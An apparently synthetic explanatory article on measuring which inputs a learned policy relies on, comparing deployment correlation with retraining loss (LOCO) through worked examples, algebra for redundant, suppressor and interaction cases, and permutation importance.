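# Which inputs a learned policy relies on: correlation at deployment and ablation with retraining

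## Learned policies, their inputs and the two measures

A learned policy is a function fitted to data and used to make decisions. Lenders use such functions to screen applications, hospitals use them to rank patients by risk, and data centres use them to schedule jobs. The function combines several inputs into a score, and a rule turns the score into an action. Anyone who has to audit the policy, repair it or save money on its sensors will want to know which inputs matter. Machine-learning researchers call inputs "features" and study this question under the name of feature importance. They have many ways to measure it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counted 26 methods that work by removing inputs.

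Deployment correlation and retraining loss are two of the simplest measures used to judge which inputs a learned policy relies on. To compute deployment correlation, an analyst observes the deployed policy and correlates each input with the policy's own score. To compute retraining loss, the analyst removes an input, retrains and records how much worse the new policy performs. The two measures can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

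### From inputs to a decision

The d inputs are X = (X_1, ..., X_d), and the score is f(X). Some policies produce a score for every action. For instance, the neural network in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) maps d input features to one number per action. Many other policies produce a single number and compare it with a threshold.

In an invented example, an insurer uses a program to approve or refuse claims. Some of its answers are wrong, and a human reviewer could correct them, but reviewing every claim would cost too much. The insurer therefore trains a policy to choose which claims go to the reviewer. The policy receives three inputs: the amount claimed, the disagreement (the share of ten related programs that give a different answer) and the number of pages in the file. Its score estimates the chance that the program's answer is wrong.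 If a wrong answer costs five times as much as a review, and the reviewer never errs, a review is worth its cost whenever that chance exceeds one in five, so the threshold is 0.2.

Suppose training has produced this formula, with the amount in thousands of dollars:

f(X) = 0.03 × amount + 0.5 × disagreement

The training data included the page count, but the formula has no term for it. A short stretch of the policy's log might look like this:

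| Claim | Amount ($1,000) | Disagreement | Pages | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.08 | automatic |
| 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.21 | review |
| 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.17 | automatic |
| 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 12 | 0.35 | review |
| 5 | 8 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.29 | review |

Researchers call this kind of problem learning to defer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes it as a routing policy that hands each case to the human or the model, and derives the ideal rule, which is to defer to the human when the human is more likely to be right than the model's most probable answer. Practical systems approximate that rule with thresholds on a score, and *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes how to set two of them.

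Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, built a policy similar to the insurer's, using real river data and a simulated reviewer. A fixed classifier predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough each day to harm salmon. A logistic regression then estimates the chance that the prediction is wrong from six groups of signals, including the prediction's confidence, the disagreement between models and the distance of the day's conditions from the training data. In the main scenario, a missed warm day is weighted 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold for review is therefore a 0.01 chance of error on days the classifier labels safe and 0.333 on days it labels warm. The policy sent 44% of the test days to review.

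### Deployment correlation

Deployment correlation is the Pearson correlation between an input and the policy's score, over the cases that the policy meets in use:

r_j = Corr(X_j, f(X)) = Cov(X_j, f(X)) / (sd(X_j) × sd(f(X)))

Cov is the covariance and sd is the standard deviation. The value ranges from −1 to 1 and is undefined for an input that never varies.

To compute the correlation, the analyst needs a log of the inputs as the policy received them and the scores before the threshold. In the insurer's log, the mean amount is 4 and the mean score is 0.22. The analyst subtracts these means from the amount and score in each row, multiplies the two deviations, and adds up the products to get 0.85. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, √(30 × 0.044) ≈ 1.15, gives r = 0.74. The same arithmetic gives 0.62 for disagreement and 0.74 for the page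 count, which is higher than the figure for the amount only in the third decimal place.

The log must cover all cases, including those handled automatically, because a file of reviewed claims contains only high scores and its correlations will differ. No step requires knowing whether the program was right about any claim, which is useful because often nobody checks the claims it lets through.

In linear regression, this measure has an older name, the structure coefficient. Nimon, Zientek and Thompson (2015), in *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*, define it as the correlation between a predictor and the regression's predicted outcome. They recommend reading it alongside the regression weights, because a predictor can have a small weight and a large structure coefficient, or the reverse. In their simulations, with samples of 20 to 200 cases, the squared coefficient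 was 0.03 too low on average. Most deployed policies log far more cases than that, and a change in the mix of cases is probably a larger concern, because r_j describes only the period that the log covers.

Some papers use unscaled versions of r_j. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses the plain covariance Cov(X_j, f(X)), which Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 as an "activation pattern" for linear models. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) divides that covariance by the variance of the score. Both versions keep the input's units, so converting an input from dollars to cents changes them but not r_j.

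### Retraining loss

Retraining loss is the fall in performance when an input is gone and the learner has had a chance to adapt:

L_j = performance with all inputs − performance after removing input j and training again

The learner is the whole training procedure, including the type of model and the way of tuning it. If the measure of performance is an error or a cost, the subtraction runs the other way. The procedure goes by several names. Statisticians call it leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, after the proposal in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016); Otto, Stamatakis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Knowledge Gain for MOOC Video Consumption*, call it drop-column importance; elsewhere it is simply ablation. In outline:

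1. Fix the learner, the measure of performance, a set of training cases and a separate set of held-out cases.
2. Choose a seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Train on all inputs and record performance on the held-out cases.
3. Delete input j from every case. Train again from scratch, with the same training cases, the same seed and the same tuning procedure, and record performance on the same held-out cases.
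4. Subtract the second figure from the first.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other seeds, and report the mean difference and its spread.
6. Put input j back and go on to the next input.
7. Test each mean against zero, with a stricter criterion when there are many inputs. The 2016 proposal divides the significance level by the number of inputs under test.

Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) used ablation with retraining in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*. Their network infers four physiological parameters of a brain model from seven summary features of simulated EEG recordings. They retrained it without each feature under nine seeds, 63 runs in all, and compared each run with the full-feature run that had the same seed and training set. They measured accuracy with R², which equals 1 when the estimates match the true parameters exactly. Removing total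 signal power lowered R² by 0.210 on average, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.009. Removing spectral slope lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.013, so a single run could easily have shown either a drop or a rise. To test a mean drop, they reversed the signs of the nine differences in all 512 possible combinations and counted how often the resulting mean was as extreme as the real one.

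Analysts are most tempted to skip step 5. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a language model repeatedly on one recipe, changing only the seed. Its benchmark had 1,000 items, which implies an error of about 3.4 percentage points either way from random sampling of the items. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. On such a task, a loss of three or four points from one pair of runs means very little. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for importance measures, likewise recommends several refits whenever the learner involves randomness.

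In the insurer example, performance is the percentage of the program's wrong answers that the policy sends to the reviewer, at a fixed number of reviews. Suppose this is 80% with all three inputs, 70% after retraining without disagreement, 79% after retraining without the amount and 80% after retraining without the page count. The losses are 10 points, 1 point and 0, so they rank the inputs in the reverse of their order by deployment correlation. A loss can also be negative, when the learner does better without an input that mostly added noise.

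Ablation with retraining requires one full training run for every input and seed. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) considers this infeasible for many large networks. It avoids these runs only for TabPFN, which reads its training data as part of its input, so "retraining" takes a single pass through the network.

### Three differences

The two measures differ first in the function they examine. Deployment correlation describes the policy in service. Retraining loss compares the performance of two policies, at least one of which has never been in service, since retraining "yields an entirely different model", as *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) puts it. Burk and colleagues distinguish between importance scores that may concern one fitted model, the learner that produces such models, or the true relation between inputs and target. LOCO with repeated refits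 concerns the learner, so its results depend on the learner as well as the input. Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026), in *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, removed inputs from classifiers that separate gamma rays from other particles in telescope images. With a random forest, removing the width of the image lowered the quality score by 1.44, from 5.79. With LightGBM, another tree-based learner, the same removal lowered the score by only 0.13, and the largest loss, 1.02, came from removing a distance measure.

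The measures also explain different quantities. Deployment correlation concerns the policy's output, whether or not that output is any good. If the insurer's policy were worthless and scored claims by page count alone, page count would have r = 1, but removing it would not hurt performance. Retraining loss concerns the policy's success, which the analyst has to define. Yu and colleagues evaluated every combination of their six signal groups. Leaving out any one group changed the policy's ability to rank errors (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by at most 0.015, from 0.889. It changed the daily cost by at most 0.011, from 0.567, and no removal increased the cost. Entropy, a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, therefore improved the ranking slightly but did not reduce the cost.

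Finally, the two measures differ in how they treat the other inputs. Deployment correlation compares each input with the score and ignores the rest. In retraining, the remaining inputs can compensate for the one removed. Without the claim amount, the insurer's learner puts weight on the page count, since long files tend to go with large claims, and it performs almost as well. Redundant inputs like these lower each other's retraining loss. A suppressor, which is unrelated to the target but cancels noise in another input, can have a large retraining loss. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, point out that a perfectly duplicated input has a LOCO value of zero. They consider this value correct but expect users to conclude from it, wrongly, that the function does not depend on the input.

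Deployment correlation shows what varies with this policy's decisions, such as what sort of claims it sends to the reviewer. Retraining loss shows which inputs the system could not do without, which matters if a sensor is expensive or a data supplier may withdraw. A large loss shows that an input is necessary, in the sense that the other inputs cannot replace it for this learner and this measure of performance.

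### Whether the deployed policy computes with the input

Neither measure is enough by itself to show which inputs a policy relies on. The page count has a deployment correlation of 0.74 but does not appear in the formula. It is an unused proxy, an input that the policy ignores but that correlates with one it uses. Correlation can also miss an input that the policy does use. A policy that sent both very small and very large claims to review would depend heavily on the amount, but the correlation could still be near zero because Pearson's r measures only linear association. The bone-strength paper rightly warns that its covariance pattern is "neither a causal effect nor a derivative".

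Retraining loss most clearly fails to measure a deployed policy's use of an input when the loss is small. The insurer's policy multiplies the amount by 0.03 in every score it produces, yet the loss is only one point. A large loss is better evidence of use, though indirect. If the deployed policy ignored an input, a learner trained without that input could arrive at the same policy, and a competent learner should lose nothing. A large drop from the deployed policy's own performance therefore suggests that the policy uses the input, unless the retraining went badly. But the baseline is usually an average over freshly trained policies, and the deployed policy may rely on different inputs from theirs. Deshmukh and colleagues call retraining a causal measure by construction, which is fair if the cause is understood as withholding a feature from training and the effect as a change in the next network's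 accuracy. Finding out what the deployed network does with the feature requires intervening on that network. Permutation scores, computed by shuffling one input while the policy stays fixed, are a step in that direction.

The evidence on how far the two measures agree comes from algebra, scores taken on frozen policies, and simulations whose designers know the role of every input. It also comes from retraining experiments on real networks, studies of policies whose actions change their own later inputs, reports on working systems, and interventions on the signals inside a network.

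## When the two measures must agree and when they can part

A linear policy with two inputs is enough to show most of the ways in which deployment correlation and retraining loss come apart. Let the score be

f = b1·X1 + b2·X2

where X1 and X2 each have mean 0 and variance 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the policy predicts its target Y as well as any function of these inputs can, so that the remaining error is noise which neither input helps to predict. Suppose also that the policy meets the same mix of cases in use as in training, and that squared error is the measure of performance.

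### The two formulas

The variance of the score is Var f = b1² + b2² + 2ρb1b2. The covariance of X1 with the score has two parts, b1 from its own term and ρb2 from the other input's term. Dividing their sum by the standard deviation of the score gives

r1 = (b1 + ρb2) / √(b1² + b2² + 2ρb1b2)

The ρb2 in the numerator is credit that X1 receives for moving together with X2. X1 receives it even when b1 is zero.

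Now delete X1 and train again. The learner's best linear guess at the missing X1 is ρX2 (for Gaussian inputs, this is the best guess of any kind), so the new score is (b2 + ρb1)·X2. It differs from the old score by b1·(X1 − ρX2), and the squared error rises by the average square of that difference:

L1 = b1²(1 − ρ²)

The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of X1's variance that X2 does not explain. Verdinelli and Wasserman give the same result for any number of inputs, as an input's squared weight times the average squared error of predicting that input from all the others. They call the squared weight the input's intrinsic importance.

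If the inputs are independent, ρ is zero and the formulas reduce to r1 = b1/√(Var f) and L1 = b1². Then r_j² = L_j / Var f for each input, so the size of the correlation and the retraining loss must rank the inputs in the same order. With weights of 2 and 1, for example, the variance is 5, the squared correlations are 0.8 and 0.2, and the losses are 4 and 1. The same holds for a linear policy with any number of independent inputs. An analyst who knew that all these conditions held could skip the retraining.

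When the inputs are correlated, the equality no longer holds, but with only two inputs both measures still rank them in the same order. Without X1, the learner has only X2, which recovers a share r2² of the score's variance, so L1 = (1 − r2²)·Var f. Likewise, L2 = (1 − r1²)·Var f, so L1 − L2 = (r1² − r2²)·Var f. The input with the larger squared correlation therefore has the larger loss.

The two measures can rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders only when there are at least three inputs. Let X1 and X2 have weight 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and add an independent X3 with weight 0.5. X1 and X2 each correlate with the score at 0.96, and X3 at only 0.25. But removing X1 and retraining adds 0.0975 to the mean squared error, while removing X3 adds 0.25. The insurer's policy has much the same structure, because the claim amount and the page count overlap, and disagreement carries information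 that neither of them has.

A looser constraint holds for any number of inputs and for nonlinear scores. After input j is removed, the learner can still use input k, which alone lets it recover at least a share r_k² of the score's variance. So L_j cannot exceed (1 − r_k²)·Var f. If one input correlates with the score at 0.99, no other input can have a retraining loss above 2% of the score's variance. The 0.99 input may also have a tiny loss.

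### Five cases

Redundant inputs produce the widest gap between a high correlation and a low loss. If b1 = b2 = 1 and ρ = 0.95, the variance of the score is 3.9, each input has r = 1.95/√3.9 = 0.987, and each has a retraining loss of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or 2.5% of the variance. The loss shrinks as the overlap grows, from 0.75 at ρ = 0.5 to 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives this decline for LOCO and contrasts it with scores from shuffling an input of the frozen policy, which do not decline. Removing both inputs together gives a loss of 3.9, the full variance of the score, so the two small losses do not mean that the policy could do without both.

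In the unused-proxy case, b1 = 1, b2 = 0 and ρ = 0.9. The score is X1, so X1 has r = 1. X2 has r = 0.9 although the policy never uses it, and its retraining loss is 0. The loss for X1 is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The claim amount and the page count in the insurer's policy are related in much the same way.

The suppressor case needs inputs with a particular structure, such as X1 = S + D and X2 = D in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025). Here S is the signal that the policy has to estimate and D is an unrelated disturbance. In a brain recording, D could be the heartbeat, with one electrode picking up both the brain signal and the heartbeat and another picking up only the heartbeat. The best policy computes X1 − X2, which equals S, so it makes no error. If S and D are independent with variance 1, the policy's score is uncorrelated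 with D, and X2 has r = 0. When the policy is retrained without X2, its best estimate of S is X1/2. The error is then (S − D)/2, which has a variance of 0.5, so removing an input with zero correlation halves the variance in S that the policy explains.

An interaction can leave two inputs uncorrelated with the target even when predicting it requires both. Let X1 and X2 be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be their product. Whatever the value of X1, the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the same holds for X2, so r = 0 for both inputs. If either input is missing, the best guess is always 0 and the squared error rises from 0 to 1, the whole variance of the target. The correlations are exactly zero because +1 and −1 are equally likely. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the same example with inputs of 0 and 1 and give each input a single-input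 importance of zero, but this is a slip. With that coding, the product can be 1 only when X1 is 1, and the correlation is 0.58.

In the last case, the measures disagree because some errors do much more harm than others. A signal is present in one case in 1,000 and raises the score by 3, and the rest of the score has variance 1 and is independent of it. Because the signal is so rare, it contributes only 9 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.009 to the variance, and r is about 0.09. Removing the signal and retraining increases squared error by the same 0.009, so under squared error the two measures agree perfectly. But if the signal marks an event that causes a loss of 1,000 when the policy misses it, and the policy catches all these events with the signal and none without it, removing the signal adds an average loss of 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 per decision, as much as a routine mistake with a loss of 1 would add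 if it occurred in every decision.

This matters even when the policy is imperfect. If the policy acts whenever the score exceeds 2 and the rest of the score is Gaussian, it catches 84% of the events when it has the signal and 2% when it doesn't, and removing the signal increases the loss by 0.82 per decision. The river-temperature policy described earlier has losses of this kind.

### What makes up the gap

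*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) decomposes the retraining loss exactly. The loss equals the variance that the input explains alone, plus a surplus for interactions, minus a term for dependence. The interaction surplus is what the learner can explain only by combining the input with the others in a way that no sum of separate effects could match. The dependence term adds together how well the input's effect can be predicted from the other inputs, how well their effect can be predicted from the input, and twice the covariance between the two effects. Predictability always lowers the loss, but the covariance can be negative, as it is for a suppressor, and then it can raise the loss.

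When the average score changes along a straight line as an input rises, the variance it explains alone is just r_j²·Var f. The deployment correlation thus supplies one term of the retraining loss:

L_j = r_j²·Var f + interaction − dependence

The table applies this to the five cases. The dependence column shows how much dependence adds to the loss, so redundancy appears as a negative number.

| Case | Input | r | Alone | Interaction | Dependence | Retraining loss |
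|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | either | 0.987 | 3.8025 | 0 | −3.705 | 0.0975 |
| Unused proxy | X1, used | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Unused proxy | X2, unused | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Suppressor | X1 = S + D | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Suppressor | X2 = D | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | either | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rare signal | the signal | 0.094 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |

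The rare signal has nothing in the middle columns. Its importance comes from the price of a miss, which squared error leaves out.

Real inputs mix these effects. König and colleagues illustrate this with house prices. Longitude and latitude have little value separately but together determine the location, so their losses come mostly from interaction. Distance from the ocean predicts prices well alone, but the learner can work it out from the coordinates.

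The effects can also cancel. In another of their examples, the target is X1 + X2 with independent Gaussian inputs, and in a second version it is X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2 with inputs that correlate at 0.5. In both versions, each input alone explains half the variance, and removing either one loses half. The performance of retrained models therefore can't distinguish the two versions, even with retraining on every subset of inputs. The deployment correlations differ, at 0.71 in the first version and 0.46 in the second, because Pearson's r measures only linear relationships and part of what each input explains in the second version is nonlinear.

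A check for redundancy that uses less compute needs one more retraining run for each pair of inputs. *iLOCO* (2025) adds the losses from removing each input alone and subtracts the loss from removing both. The redundant pair gives 0.195 − 3.9 = −3.705, and the paper correctly treats a strongly negative value as a sign that important inputs can substitute for each other. It treats a positive value as a sign of interaction, and the product example does give +1. But the suppressor pair gives 1 + 0.5 − 1 = +0.5 without any interaction, so a positive value needs further checking.

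### Patterns and filters

Researchers who decode brain activity encountered the suppressor problem early. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a linear decoder's weights from its activation pattern. The weights are a filter that combines the channels to extract the wanted signal and cancel the noise. The activation pattern, given by the covariances between the channels and the decoder's output, describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel.

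Their theorem turns one into the other. Write each input as a multiple of the score plus a remainder:

X_j = a_j·f + e_j

The remainder is uncorrelated with the score only when a_j = Cov(X_j, f)/Var f. Multiplying a_j by sd(f)/sd(X_j) gives r_j, so deployment correlation is the activation pattern in standard units. For the suppressor, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). If the inputs have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the pattern is proportional to the filter. Haufe and colleagues think inputs are hardly ever uncorrelated in brain data.

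Filters can be more misleading than the subtraction example suggests. In one of their examples, two groups of recordings differ in their average on channel 1 but not on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 1 alone correlates with the group label at 0.83, channel 2 at 0.04 (zero apart from sampling error), and the two together at 0.92. The pattern assigns everything to channel 1. Retraining without channel 2 would lower the policy's correlation with the label from 0.92 to 0.83.

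They illustrate the choice between the two measures with a surgeon and an engineer who builds a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient. The surgeon wants to know where in the brain a function resides and could cut in the wrong place if guided by the filter, so deployment correlation suits that question. The engineer wants an accurate reading, which the heartbeat channel helps provide, so retraining loss is the suitable measure.

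Another of their results limits what deployment correlation can reveal about a policy. If the policy is fitted by ordinary least squares, its errors on the training data are uncorrelated with every input, so Cov(X_j, f) = Cov(X_j, Y). On that data, r_j is then the input's correlation with the target divided by the policy's correlation with the target. The divisor is the same for every input, so the analyst could have ranked the inputs from the training data before any policy existed. The equality is only approximate for policies trained with other loss functions or with regularization, a penalty on large weights. It can also fail in deployment, when the mix of cases changes. A difference between the deployment ranking and the training-data ranking therefore points to something particular about this policy or the cases it now handles. That is a reason to compute r_j from the policy's score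 even where true outcomes are available. Gjølbye and colleagues make a similar choice for their method, arguing that using the true label would explain the task and not the model.

A smaller choice, whether to divide by the input's standard deviation, also affects the results. In a simulation with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues placed the signal equally strongly in two corners of a grid and added a strong disturbance to one of them. Covariance with the target recovered both corners, but correlation largely missed the noisy one because the disturbance inflated the variance there. Covariance can, however, favour a channel with a huge artefact that happens to relate slightly to the target. Correlation is still better for inputs in different units, though it understates how involved a noisy input is.

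### Whether a suppressor counts as important

Wilming and colleagues worked out the suppressor case for a classifier. The target is +1 or −1. X1 is the target plus noise with variance s1², X2 is noise alone with variance s2², and the two noises have correlation c. The best linear rule weights X1 and X2 in the ratio 1 to −c·s1/s2. X2's covariance with the rule's output is c·s1·s2 − (c·s1/s2)·s2², which is zero for every value of c. Most of the other methods they analysed, including permutation and several versions of Shapley values, gave X2 non-zero importance.

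The same model also gives the accuracy lost by retraining without X2. One of their plots uses s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and c = 0.8. With these values the two weights are almost equal in size, and the best classifier is right 96.9% of the time with both inputs and 86.8% with X1 alone. Removing X2 therefore lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points, although X2 on its own predicts no better than chance.

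Wilming and colleagues consider it an error for a method to credit X2, because in their view an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) contrasts this definition with one that counts an input as important if it influences the model's decision, and argues that association should be a prerequisite. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) call this requirement the statistical association property in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

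Their main argument is that people can draw false conclusions from an accurate explanation. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who hears that age is important will probably infer that older patients are at greater risk of the disease, which is false here. Similarly, a hiring model might put weight on a protected attribute to remove its influence from another input, so a non-zero weight does not establish discrimination.

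In a worked example by Martin and Haufe, a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with variance 100. For a given reading, a good model estimates a lower risk of diabetes after a larger breakfast, because breakfast explains more of the reading. Shapley values therefore show carbohydrate as evidence against diabetes, but it would be absurd to infer that carbohydrate protects people from the disease. The negative association comes from collider bias. Diabetes and carbohydrate intake are unrelated, but both raise the glucose reading, so they become related once the reading is known. Carbohydrate intake has a variance of 625, so it adds 0.4² × 625 = 100 to the variance of the reading. This doubles the noise variance for a model that doesn't have carbohydrate intake as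 an input.

Verdinelli and Wasserman take the opposing view, which defines importance by the prediction function. They propose as an axiom that an input's importance should be zero if and only if the best prediction does not depend on it. A second axiom sets importance in a linear model equal to the squared weight. Under these axioms, the suppressor X2 in X1 − X2 is as important as X1, the input it corrects. They consider the weight a clear measure of importance in a linear model, but they concede that this is debatable and say their main conclusions do not need the second axiom.

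Defenders of the association requirement do not accept the drop in performance as proof. Haufe and colleagues (2026) observe that removing a suppressor always lowers performance, so methods that credit suppressors will always do better on tests that remove inputs. They consider such tests unable to settle whether an explanation is correct. This objection is fair for explanations of the disease or the glucose reading. It is less relevant to someone deciding whether to keep paying for the age field, because that person needs to know how much performance would drop without it.

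They also question whether a policy "uses" a suppressor, since the output of X1 − X2 is independent of X2. If the heartbeat grows stronger, both electrodes record the increase and the score doesn't change. But if the second electrode fails and reads zero, the score becomes S + D and the squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is worse than the 0.5 a retrained policy would have. The policy is therefore very sensitive to the heartbeat sensor, though not to the heartbeat itself. The sensor seems more relevant to the question of which inputs a policy relies on, and by that standard the policy relies on the suppressor.

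Interactions are the harder problem for the association requirement. When the target is the product of two balanced ±1 inputs, neither input alone has any association with the target, so requiring one would exclude both. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one input at a time is not enough, and propose measuring how much an input reveals about the target when the analyst sets the other inputs by intervention instead of observing them. Setting the glucose reading this way breaks its link with diabetes, so the importance of breakfast drops to zero, while the two inputs in the product keep their importance. However, the analyst needs a causal diagram of where the data came from, which a policy's log does not contain.

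Gjølbye and colleagues try to separate the two situations without a diagram. They combine both in one problem with inputs s1 + d, s2 − d and d, where the target is the sign of s1·s2. The policy needs all three inputs, but each has a deployment correlation of exactly zero with the best smooth score, s1·s2. Their method computes the activation pattern only among cases close to the one under study, where the score is nearly linear. It gives the first two inputs non-zero values and the suppressor, d, a value of zero. An analyst could adapt the idea by computing r_j within narrow groups of similar cases, if the log has enough of them.

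In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues narrow the disagreement considerably. They accept that no single explanation can serve a regulator checking for discrimination, a doctor checking that a model relies on biologically relevant inputs, and a developer looking for inputs to prune. The developer needs the set of inputs that the model uses, including suppressors.

### Importance without a ground truth

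Verdinelli and Wasserman reach a similar position from statistics. They quote Hama, Mase and Owen, who wrote in 2022 that "there is no ground truth for variable importance", only several definitions with different trade-offs. *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2019) sorts definitions by the null hypothesis they test, which is that the input is unrelated to the target for marginal importance, and that it adds no information about the target once the other inputs are known for conditional importance. For a policy that predicts as well as possible, deployment correlation is a marginal measure and retraining loss is a conditional one. The 2019 paper notes that marginal measures tend to favour correlated inputs.

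Neither kind of measure shows how strongly the function depends on an input. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, designed a variant of LOCO to measure this. It estimates what the loss would be if the input were independent of the other inputs, but its own distribution and the target's relation to all the inputs stayed the same. For a linear policy with unit-variance inputs, the result is b_j² for any ρ, so each redundant input scores 1 and the unused proxy scores 0.

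The decorrelated score is hard to estimate because it averages over predictions for cases that never happen, where the fitted function is guesswork. For example, if two standardized inputs correlate at 0.95, the difference between them in a case with X1 = 2 and X2 = −2 is more than 12 standard deviations from its mean. Verdinelli and Wasserman found that estimates without further assumptions could behave poorly and had wide confidence intervals, so they recommended simpler, partly linear models.

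By 2023 they were calling the correction for correlation a "Faustian bargain". They settled on a milder change, dividing the ordinary LOCO value by the average squared error of predicting the input from the others. In a linear model this also gives b_j², which for a redundant input is 0.0975/0.0975 = 1. The method needs no impossible cases in the linear setting, but with near-duplicates it divides one very small estimate by another, and with exact duplicates it gives 0/0.

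In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) recommend different measures for different goals. They recommend LOCO and similar measures for selecting inputs, buying data and compressing a model, because information shared between inputs is redundant for those purposes. They propose a different score for describing which inputs carry the predictive signal. To compute it, they convert the inputs into independent components, measure the importance of each component and divide that importance among the original inputs. For Gaussian inputs and a linear policy, this reproduces a division of explained variance that Genizi published in 1993.

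The four definitions give very different values to the second input in three of the cases. The figures assume Gaussian inputs:

| Measure | Redundant | Unused proxy | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that X2 explains alone, r2²·Var f | 3.80 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Retraining loss | 0.0975 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disentangled importance | 1.95 | 0.405 | 0.25 |
| Total variance of the score | 3.9 | 1 | 1 |

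The suppressor's score can be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, all correctly calculated. Disentangled importance assigns about 40% of the total to a proxy that the function ignores, which is defensible as a measure of where the signal can be found but misleading as a measure of what the policy computes. Only the decorrelated score consistently separates inputs that have a weight from inputs that don't, and it describes the best possible function, which a deployed policy may only approximate.

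### How common the cases are

The formulas give the size of the disagreement once the weights, correlations and costs are known, but only empirical study can show how often deployed policies contain redundant inputs, proxies, suppressors, interactions or rare signals. An analyst can find simple redundancy by correlating each pair of inputs in a log. More complicated redundancy is easy to miss. For example, an input that is the sum of ten independent inputs with equal variances correlates with each of them at only 0.32, even though the ten together can replace it completely.

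Haufe and colleagues state in 2026 that suppressors "occur widely in real-world datasets". They give examples, such as age, lighting and weather, but no count. Perfect suppressors are probably uncommon, and Wilming and colleagues do not expect real ones to always be free of the signal. If X2 were D plus a fifth of S, its deployment correlation would be 0.20 and its retraining loss would still be 0.5. An analyst looking for suppressors should therefore check inputs with low correlations as well as those at zero.

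## Scores taken on the frozen policy

An analyst can also change an input to the deployed policy and measure how the output changes, without training anything. Like deployment correlation, these frozen-policy scores describe the deployed policy, but they require intervening on its inputs rather than only observing them. They usually take far less computation than retraining, because the analyst can use the same trained policy to score every input. The methods differ mainly in what value the analyst substitutes for the original, and this choice can determine whether an input scores zero or ranks near the top.

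### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average many decision trees, but it works with any policy:

1. Run the policy on cases with known outcomes and record the average error.
2. Shuffle the values of input j among the cases, leaving the other inputs and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the same policy on the shuffled cases and record the error again.
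4. Subtract the first error from the second. Repeat with new shuffles and average the differences.

As a formula:

P_j = E[loss(Y, f(X_j′, X_−j))] − E[loss(Y, f(X))]

Here X_−j stands for all inputs except j, and X_j′ is the value of input j from a randomly chosen case.

In the linear policy of the previous section, the shuffle changes the score by b_j(X_j′ − X_j). The old and new values are unrelated and each has variance 1, so the squared error rises by 2b_j² on average, whatever the correlation ρ. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the same result for any linear policy fitted by least squares. For linear policies, permutation importance is therefore twice the decorrelated LOCO of Verdinelli and Wasserman. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also links the two measures.

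A variant of the shuffling test needs no outcomes, because it compares the policy's scores before and after the shuffle. In the insurer's five-claim log, the mean squared change in score is 0.0108 when the claim amounts are shuffled and 0.0080 when disagreement is shuffled. Shuffling the page count doesn't change the scores, even though its correlation at deployment is 0.74.

When the analyst compares scores with scores, a zero means that no shuffle changed a score, so the policy ignores the input over the range of the data. A zero from comparing scores with outcomes can also come from a policy that uses the input without gaining accuracy from it. For example, the worthless policy imagined earlier scores claims by page count alone. Shuffling the page counts would replace its useless scores with equally useless ones, leaving the average error the same. Comparing scores with scores is therefore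 the safer test of whether a policy uses an input.

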